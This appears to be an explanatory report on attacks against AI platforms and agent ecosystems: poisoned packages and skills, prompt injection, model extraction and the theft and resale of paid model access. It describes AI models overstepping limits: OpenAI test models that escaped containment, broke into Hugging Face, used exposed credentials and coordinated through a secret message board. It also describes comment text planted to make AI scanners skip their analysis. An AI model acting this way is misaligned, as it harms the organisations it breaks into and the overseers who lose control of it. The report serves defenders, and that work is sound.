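# Security threats to AI platforms and agent ecosystems

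## What are AI platforms and agent ecosystems made of, and what do attackers want from them?

AI platforms are the services and servers through which people and programs use AI models, such as a provider's paid online service or a rented machine on which a firm runs its own model. Agent ecosystems are the collections of add-ons, tools and software packages that AI agents install and call on. Some attackers steal access to models and run up bills in someone else's name, while others plant malicious content in a component that many AI systems will later install.

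Protection against such attacks is part of AI security. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on their availability and loss of integrity, at every stage from development to daily operation. The report uses "AI safety" only for whether a system behaves reliably and in line with human values.

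Software that calls language models is widespread. GitHub reported in *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* that more than 1.1 million public repositories import a toolkit for calling them, 178% more than a year earlier.

### One request and the parts it passes through

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to add a web page where customers can download their invoices as PDFs. A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or edits software. It is often an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this loop in the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, where the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats the cycle. The model's context is all the input it has at a given turn, from the developer's request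 to the latest tool result.

The assistant in this example runs on the developer's own computer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, this lets it access the project's files and run any command the developer could run from the command line, including build tools and scripts.

The assistant first looks for guidance on PDF files and finds a skill. A skill is an add-on for an agent, made of written instructions and sometimes scripts. In the open Agent Skills format, it is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. At start-up, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions into context and follows them, opening other files in the folder or running the scripts as needed.

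Anthropic, which devised the format, uses a PDF skill as its example in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). The skill's folder includes a Python script that extracts the fields of a form, and the model can run the script without loading it into context. This saves context space and makes the result repeatable, but it also means that the agent can run code that neither the model nor the developer has read.

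Next the assistant needs to know how the company stores its invoices, so it queries the database through an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through that standard. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application that the developer uses the "host", which creates a separate "client" to talk to each server. A server can run on the same computer as the host or elsewhere on the internet. Under this design, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server.

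That separation has a limit, because the host gathers material from all the servers for one model to read. Each server also supplies a plain-language description of its tools, and *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model treats this description as trusted context. A server that cannot see the others can therefore still supply text to the model that uses them all.

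Agent marketplaces are public catalogues where developers find skills, plugins and tools, and from which users or agents install them. The supply is large. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, a year after the standard appeared. By then, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had also adopted MCP.

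To produce the PDF, the assistant installs a package from a package registry, a public store of reusable software such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package usually relies on other packages, its dependencies, which have dependencies of their own, and one install command can fetch them all. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis et al., 2022) reports that modern applications include hundreds or thousands of dependencies, so their nominal developers wrote only a small part of the code they ship.

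Throughout its work, the agent sends requests to a language model. To use a paid model it needs an API key, a secret string that lets a program use an online service at the key owner's expense. The company in the example has accounts with several model providers, so it runs an AI gateway, software that passes requests to the providers and holds the keys for all of them. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway. Real Python's *LiteLLM* describes an interface to more than 100 providers, for teams that want a single key for every model they use. The gateway issues "virtual" keys to teams or projects in place of the providers' real keys, and tracks their spending against budgets. Langfuse's *What is an LLM gateway?* describes the drawback as "one more hop and one more system to operate".

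The gateway can send a request to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose data centres do the computing, or to a self-hosted model, which the company runs on graphics processors that it owns or rents. Self-hosted models are usually open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters (the "weights") so that anyone can download and run the model. A server program such as Ollama or vLLM answers requests to the self-hosted model.

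The two routes differ in how they control access. In the sample code in LiteLLM's *Getting Started*, the calls to OpenAI and Anthropic include an API key, while the call to Ollama includes only a network address on the developer's own machine. That is harmless on a single laptop, but if the address is open to the internet and has no other protection, anyone who finds it can use the processors behind it.

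### Why these parts attract attackers

Model use is expensive, and the provider charges it to the owner of the API key. A thief can use a copied key until somebody notices and cancels it. The owner of a self-hosted server pays no fee per request, but its graphics processors are expensive to buy or rent, and an attacker's jobs take capacity from the owner's. Using someone else's processors or paid AI service without permission is called compute hijacking.

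Keys are also concentrated in a few places. A developer who leaks one key exposes one account, whereas an intruder who controls a gateway may reach every provider account behind it. Yang and colleagues observe that malicious code in a widely used gateway library can also read prompts and answers, because it sits in the path of every request. They add that an organisation can expose the same keys by accidentally publishing a configuration file on the web.

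Agents also accumulate secrets. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists users' prompts, internal documents and the API keys of connected tools among the things agentic systems hold. The agencies conclude that accumulating these makes such systems attractive targets.

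An agent acts with its user's permissions, although products include checks on what it does. Anthropic's Claude Code starts interactive sessions in a mode where a separate model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In a manual mode, the developer approves sensitive actions instead. Even then, an approved command can write anywhere the developer's account can. To restrict such commands at the operating-system level, the developer has to turn on a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach.

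The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with an invented case. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log records each step under the agent's trusted identity, so nothing looks wrong. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because it misuses its high privileges on behalf of someone who has few.

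Language models are unusually easy to confuse in this way because they receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it for interview. The model processes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as text from which to predict what comes next.

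Ordinary security tools help less here than one might expect. Yang and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab argue that many AI components are too new to appear in the databases that scanners use to recognise software. Scanners also commonly decide whether a program is vulnerable by checking whether its version falls within an affected range, but the model server llama.cpp uses build labels such as "b7824", which a standard comparison can misjudge. The Tencent team has a stake in this diagnosis because it offers its own scanner as the remedy, but a security team can check the point about version labels for itself.

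### What an attacker can gain

Chang and colleagues list 19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques for pursuing them. Most of what attackers want from platforms and agents falls into five broad categories: computing power (including paid model use), credentials, data, the models themselves, and influence over what an agent does. The table follows the invoice request from the developer's machine to the processors.

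| Layer | What is there | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The user's permissions, files and conversation | Influence over the agent's actions; data; credentials |
| Skills and MCP servers | Instructions, scripts, tool descriptions, connections to company systems | Influence over the agent; data that passes through the tools; credentials for connected services |
| Packages from a registry | Code that runs on the developer's machine and in the finished product | Credentials, data and computing power wherever the code runs |
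| AI gateway | Keys for several providers; prompts and answers in transit | Credentials; data; paid model use |
| Provider account | An API key and the credit behind it | Paid model use at the owner's expense |
| Self-hosted model server | Graphics processors and model weights | Computing power; models to copy or tamper with |

Attackers can use what they gain at one layer to reach another. For example, a malicious package may find a gateway's password on a developer's laptop. The attacker can then use the password to take provider keys from the gateway, and use those keys to run models. An attacker can therefore start at whichever layer has the weakest protection. The Tencent team similarly notes that some self-hosted tools for building AI workflows let users run code as one of the steps, so a stranger who finds an open server can control the host machine and its processors.

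### Supply-chain poisoning before AI agents

Several of these layers consist of other people's work, which exposes them to supply-chain poisoning. In this kind of attack, the attacker targets a supplier instead of the intended victim, putting malicious content into a component that others will install or rely on. The method is older than AI agents, and a case from 2018 shows how little it can require.

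The npm package event-stream, a JavaScript tool for handling streams of data, had more than 1.5 million weekly downloads, and over 1,500 other packages depended on it. According to Arvanitis and colleagues, a stranger offered to help maintain it, and its creator accepted and handed over publishing rights. The new maintainer made a few harmless edits, then on 9 September 2018 made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream, specifying a range of acceptable versions instead of a single one. On 5 October, a version within that range appeared with malicious code hidden inside.

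Many projects had set their version requirements just as loosely, so they automatically installed the new event-stream and, with it, flatmap-stream. Pinning guards against this by fixing every component, including indirect dependencies, to one exact, reviewed version until somebody decides to update it.

Most people who installed the package were not harmed. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code did nothing unless it ran in the build process of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. There it inserted itself into the finished app, which then looked for accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash and sent their private keys to the attacker. Copay shipped the code to customers in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0. The narrow targeting also helped hide the code, which was discovered because it used an outdated function that triggered a warning in an unrelated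 project. npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, more than seven weeks after the malicious version became available.

The invoice request relies on suppliers of the same kind at almost every step: whoever wrote the PDF package, the skill, the MCP server, the gateway and the open-weight model. In 2018, the attacker behind event-stream had to write working code and disguise it, but a poisoned skill may need only a few sentences, because the agent acts on what the model reads. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct its model to send data out, and advises users to read any skill from a less trusted source before installing it. Programs have also begun to choose suppliers in place of people, so a developer who asks for an invoice page may never learn which package the agent picked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list among the risks that agents and tools load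 new packages while running, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names close to those of legitimate ones.

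## How does attacking an AI system differ from using AI to attack?

The stolen keys, hijacked servers and poisoned components described so far all involve attacks on AI systems. Much of the news about AI and hacking is instead about people using AI to attack ordinary targets, such as a company's website or a government's email. The two kinds of attack have different victims and need different defences, although some incidents combine them.

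### Two ways of drawing the line

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) divides the activity the group had seen by May into "AI as a tool" and "AI as a target". *A double-edged bleeding edge*, by the security company Sophos, makes almost the same distinction between "malicious use of AI" and "malicious targeting of AI". The two differ more in what they include in each category.

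| | AI used to attack | AI under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Finding software flaws and writing exploits; disguising malware; letting a model steer malware; research and reconnaissance; influence operations; anonymous, large-scale access to paid models | Supply-chain attacks on AI components, through malicious skills and compromised code packages |
| Sophos | AI-generated, AI-augmented and AI-orchestrated attacks | Compromise through an agent; fake AI software; poisoned models; attacks on the model itself |

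Google sorts uses of AI by the job the model does, such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In May, Google reported its first case of criminals with a "zero-day" exploit (one for a flaw the software's maker does not know about) that it believed they had developed with AI. The signs of AI use were the script's textbook style, many explanatory notes and made-up severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the flaw first.

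Sophos sorts attacks that use AI by how much of the work the AI does. In an AI-generated attack, a model produces a script, a fake website or a phishing message, and a person does the rest. In an AI-augmented attack, the model contributes while the attack is running. LameHug, a piece of malware that appeared in Ukraine in 2025, used a language model to write new commands for each computer it infected. In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps. Sophos's fullest example is a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about thirty targets, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The operators gave strategic direction and used Claude Code to scan for weaknesses, break into a server, collect credentials and move through the victim's cloud systems.

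Google's list of attacks on AI systems is short and consists of incidents that it investigated or followed. Sophos also includes attacks that it merely considers realistic. Its first subcategory covers a coding agent that installs a poisoned package during a task or relies on a compromised MCP server. Another covers poisoned models, whose behaviour an attacker changes by tampering with their training data or the documents they retrieve. Sophos had no evidence of model poisoning outside research, though attackers have hidden ordinary backdoors in model files.

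Attacks on the model itself include copying it by querying it, extracting its training data, and working out whether a particular person's record was in that data. Attackers may also try to make the model misclassify an input, such as a road sign they have subtly altered.

The subcategory for fake AI software fits less well. It covers malware that attackers promote through advertisements and search results to people looking for a popular AI tool. The victim wanted to install an AI product, but the attack may not involve any AI system.

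### One example of each

Google's report of November 2026 describes a clear case of attackers using AI as a tool. Google's analysts found a system of several linked AI agents, which they named exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The agents compare the code of widely used programs before and after a security fix to infer what the flaw was, then write an exploit for it and run it automatically. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

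This attack does not depend on the victims using AI. Google's analysts believe it was the first cyberattack to run from start to finish without a person involved, although people set it up. A configuration file, with comments in Russian, contained instructions for the user on where to enter the API keys.

Google Threat Intelligence Group cites OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer, as an example of AI as a target. In early 2026, attackers distributed packages that looked like OpenClaw skills but contained hidden code for running commands on the user's machine. The attackers needed no AI of their own because they relied on the access that users had already given the agent.

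### Why the difference matters for defence

Sophos calls malicious use of AI "a productivity and volume problem". A filter that catches phishing messages may also catch those written by a model, but AI lets attackers send more of them, in more versions, and adapt faster when an attempt fails.

After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, according to Otto. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. That count does not separate flaws found with AI from the rest, so it is weak evidence of AI's contribution.

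The evidence on speed is better. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) describes criminals who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. They used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) identifies them as TeamPCP, a group that also poisons software packages. A security team that reviews its alerts once a day would probably have noticed the theft only after it was over.

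Sophos sees malicious targeting as more a matter of trust and supply chains. Poisoned packages existed before agents, but an agent shortens the time between when a package is published and when it runs inside a company, because no person stops to read the change notes. Deciding in advance which suppliers an agent may use and what it may access helps more here than faster detection. Sophos therefore recommends policy, secure design and limits on permissions.

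The two sets of defences overlap. LameHug's commands differed from one computer to the next, so defenders could not rely on looking for a known sequence. Sophos names traffic to AI services as one of the few reliable signs of such malware. But if a company's own staff and programs use those services all day, its defenders first have to know which AI traffic is legitimate. An inventory of the company's AI systems therefore helps against both kinds of attack.

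Keeping the categories apart also makes statistics more useful. Sophos gives the hypothetical example of a report that "AI-related incidents are up 300%". The figure would mean little if it combined phishing messages written by a chatbot with coding agents that had installed a backdoor. A company might respond to the phishing by improving its mail filter, which would do nothing about the backdoors.

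### What the MITRE frameworks cover

Many security teams record attacks in a shared vocabulary from MITRE, an American non-profit. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do to computer systems in general. It consists of tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage (such as getting initial access), and techniques, which are ways of achieving them (such as phishing). MITRE ATLAS applies the same structure to AI. According to Sophos, the November 2025 version of ATLAS had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, and MITRE added more on agents during 2026.

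Sophos finds that ATLAS concentrates on attacks against AI, covers attacks on models in the most depth, and gives only marginal coverage to attackers' use of AI. ATT&CK had no identifier for the software around the model in the Chinese campaign with Claude Code, which let the model link the stages of the attack and decide what to do next. The campaign involved about thirty ATT&CK techniques, but Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that this software, not the number of techniques, set it apart.

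The appendix to Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report lists phishing as the ATT&CK technique for attackers who researched their victims with a language model. A team would record the same technique if a person had done the research. ATT&CK also has an entry for obtaining AI capabilities, but it covers only the preparation for an attack.

The same appendix suggests that Sophos somewhat understates what ATLAS covers. Google matched what it had seen to twelve ATLAS techniques, and only one, the compromise of an AI supply chain, concerns poisoned AI software. Most of the others describe attackers using AI, such as "Generate Deepfakes" and "Deploy AI Agent". A team that wants to record how an attacker used AI may therefore find a suitable label in ATLAS even when the victim was an ordinary website.

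### Attackers go around the model

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported that attackers had succeeded by targeting the software that connects AI models to other systems, such as open-source libraries, connectors to outside data and the configuration files of skills. Throughout early 2026, they had not found a way past the "core security logic" of frontier models, the most capable models available. Three months before that report, Google (2026) had similarly seen no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by the persistent, well-organised groups that often work for states.

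Google's finding that frontier models are resilient is limited to core security as Google defines it, and an attacker can still sometimes talk a model out of a refusal. The same May report describes hackers who told Gemini, Google's own model, to act as a security expert so that it would help them look for flaws in routers. Google also has a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. Whether or not it is correct, defenders still have to consider attacks on libraries and skills, because the ones Google documented worked without any flaw in the model.

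By September, attackers had found more inventive ways to use the software around AI models. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes malware that plants configuration files in the project folders of coding assistants, so that the assistant runs the attacker's scripts. The group behind it also put text in the comments of its malicious code to make AI-based security scanners fail or skip their analysis. Both methods mislead a model through what it reads, without changing the model itself. Neither Mitchell's account of the September report nor Otto's account of the November one mentions an attacker breaking the core security of a frontier model. The main change in September was a rise in attempts to take or copy models, and in November it was the automation of attacks on other targets.

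### Stealing and copying models

An attacker can steal a proprietary model by breaking in and taking the model's files. Google's incident response unit, Mandiant, investigated a case in which attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them unless it paid a ransom. Mitchell reports a similar attempt against a company that generates media with AI, where the stolen material included source code, prompts, skills and model scripts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a Chinese state espionage group, which Google calls UNC6508, targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America.

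In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train another model, the "student", to imitate it, all without breaking into any system. This training method, called distillation, also has legitimate uses. Google offers it as a service, but its terms forbid distilling Gemini without permission. In February 2026 Google attributed the attempts it had stopped to researchers and private companies around the world. TechInformed describes one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. By September, some campaigns involved more than 100 million prompts across text, images, audio and video. The two figures do not measure growth, because the first describes a single cluster and the second the largest campaigns.

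Extraction is hard to spot because each query may look like normal use. Sophos notes that the pattern may appear only when a provider examines queries in bulk over time. SecurityWeek reports that Google has deployed real-time defences meant to make the student model perform worse.

### When stolen access powers an attack

Some of the people behind the extraction campaigns hid their identity by using other customers' stolen credentials to attack the AI system. Such cases are hard to classify as either attacking an AI system or using AI to attack.

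Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI can overlap, as when attackers use AI to steal access to AI services. In 2026, Google found a server hosting "Recon", a system its operators had designed to collect credentials with AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the system came to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for AI services. The operators could use these keys for further attacks or sell them.

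Mitchell describes another intrusion, in which an attacker got into a company's cloud account through an exposed access token. The attacker switched on the company's AI services, started new machines and requested a higher quota of graphics processors. At that stage the company was the target. If the attacker had then used those models to write malware to attack a bank, AI would have been a tool in the second attack, and investigators using the cloud provider's records would have traced it to the first company. The same applies when criminals use hijacked model servers to carry out attacks.

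Google Threat Intelligence Group puts anonymous access to paid models under "AI as a tool", because attackers want it for their operations. The methods it describes include pooling many accounts behind one relay and registering accounts automatically to exploit free trials. Sophos has no separate subcategory for stolen model access, either under attacks on AI or under attacks using AI. For the owner of a stolen key, the theft is an attack on an AI system, and the remedy is to cancel the key and find out how it leaked. The organisation attacked with that access is dealing with an ordinary intrusion. Sophos advises defenders to record "who's using what against whom", and in these cases a team needs to do so for both the key theft and the intrusion.

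### When there is no outside attacker

Both classifications also assume that someone intends harm. A July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, calls that assumption into question.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intruder in part of its production systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know who was running it or which model it used. The intruder had entered through the systems that process datasets and spread to several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. It had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. It had not yet established whether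 the intruder had accessed customer or partner data. The company reported the incident to law enforcement.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to help separate real warnings from routine noise. Its staff then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with frontier models from commercial providers. The providers' safeguards, which are meant to stop people using AI to attack, blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an incident, though it did not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards.

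Five days after that announcement, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks, to measure the most they could do. The models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

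OpenAI said its security team had also noticed unusual activity. By the time the two companies were in contact, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems and begun to reconstruct what had happened. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. By then, OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

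On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report showing that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its models had already been exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. On the same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, requested by OpenAI, which focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their analysis could not test OpenAI's account of the warning signs from weeks earlier.

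On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company failed to stop its agents from hacking Hugging Face and deceived the public about this and similar incidents. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the state, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

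For Hugging Face, the incident was both an attack on an AI platform and an attack using AI, because AI agents carried out the intrusion. The company responded much as it would have to a criminal attack, by closing the entry point, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. Neither category fits the incident from OpenAI's side. In Sophos's AI-orchestrated intrusion, an operator directs an agent against a victim, but OpenAI's staff were testing the models and had not chosen Hugging Face as a target. Nor had anyone misled the agents with a poisoned package or a planted instruction. The most direct way to prevent such an incident is for the developer to contain and monitor its models during tests. OpenAI tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat.

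The incident also raises doubt about the "first" that Google announced in November, because Hugging Face had already said that an autonomous agent system carried out the July intrusion from end to end. Google's claim can still hold if it refers only to deliberate attacks.

Intent is difficult to infer from the traces an intruder leaves. On 16 July, Hugging Face had a detailed log of the agents' actions and still referred to an "attacker", a reasonable reading of the evidence. The company learned otherwise only because OpenAI came forward. When a security team has to label an incident in its first days, it can usually say which systems the intruder reached and whether AI agents were involved, but it may have to leave the motive open.

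## How is paid access to AI models stolen and resold?

LLMjacking is compute hijacking in which an attacker gains access to language models through stolen credentials or an unprotected server. The provider accepts a stolen credential as valid, so the thief does not need to break into a server or get past the model's safeguards.

An API key from a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic mainly lets a thief use that provider's models. A credential for a cloud account can be worth more, because the large cloud companies resell other firms' models through services such as Bedrock at Amazon Web Services (AWS). With enough permissions, the thief can also create new users, switch on models the owner has never used and order more processors.

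### How a key leaks and how thieves test it

Many keys leak when a developer writes one into a program or settings file and accidentally publishes it. Deleting the key from the file does not help, because copies remain in the project's history and with anyone who has already downloaded it. Google and Mandiant saw this and several other routes in the cases that inform Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) describes how thieves took keys from public GitHub repositories, used stolen GitHub tokens to get into private ones, and found a badly configured key on a cloud machine. Poisoned software can also steal keys, as it did in the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026.

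*Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) describes how one set of thieves used a fake page that invited employees to join a group for AI users. The page sent them to the AI provider's real site and asked them to copy a block of technical text there and paste it back into the page. The text contained a live login token, so the thieves didn't need a password or the code from the employee's phone.

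Other thieves search websites automatically. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that offered files with what looked like AWS credentials. Over six days, a thief using machines rented from Google's cloud took 53 of them. The thief's script posed as AI companies' web crawlers and looked for files where developers keep keys, including coding assistants' settings. Within ten seconds of each theft, somebody tried the credentials on the cheapest generative model in Bedrock.

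Thieves test stolen credentials before using or selling them, because a credential may have expired or may belong to an account with no access to models. O RLY CYBER (2026) summarizes research by the monitoring company Datadog on how this usually happens on AWS. The thief confirms that the key works, lists the models available in several regions, and sends one of them a tiny prompt with the reply limited to four tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers measure and charge for use. Some tools also check how much credit the account has, and some look specifically for Anthropic's Claude models. Google saw tests limited to a single token, which kept the volume too low to set off alerts. Security teams can search their logs for such requests, because few ordinary programs limit a model's reply to one token.

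Researchers at Stony Brook University measured how quickly thieves find and use exposed keys. According to Heaton, they put working keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic into 300 decoy packages of ready-to-run software on eight public registries, and did not advertise them. A bot tested one of the AWS keys 7.86 seconds after publication. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks, and then somebody used up the balance in less than 24 hours. The researchers think that thieves had checked the keys, resold them and held them until a buyer wanted them. An owner who sees no strange charges in the first few days therefore cannot assume that the key is still secret. Every AI key whose balance thieves used up in the experiment had unrestricted permissions.

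### How thieves gain a lasting hold on the account

A thief who relies on one leaked key loses everything when the owner cancels it. The security company Fortinet investigated a case in 2026 in which an intruder avoided that problem, and Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reproduces its account. The intruder had a leaked access key for an AWS account. The key had full administrator permissions and no expiry date. The intruder took three steps:

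1. Create a new user in the victim's account.
2. Subscribe that user to one or more models through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for outside software and services.
3. Send requests to the models, with the charges going to the victim.

The new user would have let the intruder keep access after the leaked key was cancelled. The subscription gave the intruder access to models that the account did not yet have. Fortinet says that thieves in such attacks typically also create a long-term API key that works only for Bedrock, but does not list that step among those it observed here. These steps do not show whether the intruder wanted the models for personal use or for resale, since both begin in the same way.

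A company that has never used AI can still be billed for it, because the thief can switch models on. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several of Google's cases, the victim had not activated any AI service before the intrusion.

Attackers in Google's other cases tried different ways to keep their access. A group Google tracks as UNC6993 tried to create more API keys and enable more services in its victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on another attacker, who used a "burn and rotate" method. This attacker signed victims up for pay-as-you-go access to expensive models, then kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people. Providers limit how fast each account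 can send requests, and a new account starts with a new limit. The attacker also watched the victim's billing page to track the cost of the theft. Heaton mentions an intruder who disguised a secret account as an internal billing tool.

Duggan had earlier written about attackers who linked their own cloud projects to a victim's billing account and ran a model in those projects. A victim who checked only the activity in its own projects would have found nothing wrong.

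The theft is hard to detect from individual requests because, according to Fortinet, Bedrock cannot distinguish a request made with a stolen but valid identity from a legitimate one. Fortinet therefore advises against treating an account's first use of Bedrock as proof of an attack without a second sign, such as a new user or an unfamiliar network address. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical incident. A company can follow both recommendations only if it has already decided who may activate such services, because otherwise its security team cannot tell an intruder from a colleague trying out a new model.

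### How a proxy turns stolen keys into a subscription

A single stolen key is an unreliable product because its owner may cancel it at any moment. Resellers solve this by pooling many keys behind a proxy, a server that forwards other people's requests.

The proxy works like the AI gateway that a company runs for its own staff, except that the provider keys behind it are stolen. A customer pays the reseller and receives a network address and a key that the reseller issued. For each request, the proxy picks a stolen key that still works. If an owner cancels a key, the proxy switches to another and the customer may not notice. The requests appear to the provider to come from the key's owner, and the customer never sees the stolen key.

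Google calls these services "LLM mixers". It has observed a "division of labor" between the criminals who break into accounts and those who run the mixers (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). In one investigation, Google saw two separate groups coordinate in this way. Resellers can build on free, open-source gateways that already pool keys and measure use.

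Some customers don't know that the access they are buying is stolen. Red Sky Alliance describes campaigns that sold it as an ordinary chatbot subscription. The reseller can read these customers' prompts and the answers, which all pass through its proxy. Customers may also not know which model they are using. One attacker in Google's report offered several companies' models under a single invented brand name.

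### From an estimate in 2024 to million-dollar bills

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024 after finding thieves using stolen cloud credentials to access language models. It estimated that an attack could cost a victim about $46,000 a day. Red Sky Alliance repeats that figure for Claude 2-generation models and adds that the cost could exceed $100,000 a day with Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. Both figures are estimates of possible charges, not actual bills.

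Thieves developed the practice quickly. In *LLMjacking*, a later account from Sysdig, Morin (2026) reports that they began targeting the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release. They also moved from using models a victim had already enabled to enabling new ones, as in the Fortinet case. Morin dates the commercial stage to early 2026, when researchers described a resale campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar.

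As early as December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it tracks as Storm-2139 over resold access. In February 2025 it publicly named four of the accused, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, members collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, used them to get into its Azure OpenAI service and sold the access to others. Microsoft says they also supplied instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. These buyers wanted output that the service's rules forbade, as well as a lower price.

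By November 2026, Google was reporting actual charges, which exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Muncaster reports that the victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Google contrasts these thefts with cryptojacking, in which criminals use a victim's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking uses up resources gradually, whereas a thief with access to expensive models can run up a large bill within hours. TechRadar reports six-figure costs in six minutes, but nothing it quotes from Google supports that.

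As Duggan notes, Google does not give the number of incidents or victims, or the total loss. Google, which sells both cloud services and help with break-ins, chose which cases to show, so the figures are not averages. They show that losses on this scale occur, but a company cannot use them to estimate its own likely loss. In Duggan's earlier case, a thief used the stolen key of a non-profit that evaluates AI to run up about $600,000 in model use over three weeks, which suggests that such bills are not limited to the cases Google chose.

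### What the Jet Night figures add up to

Jet Night, the best-documented reseller, advertised an "unlimited" plan with access to leading models for about $60 a month. Duggan says a legitimate equivalent typically costs $100 to $250.

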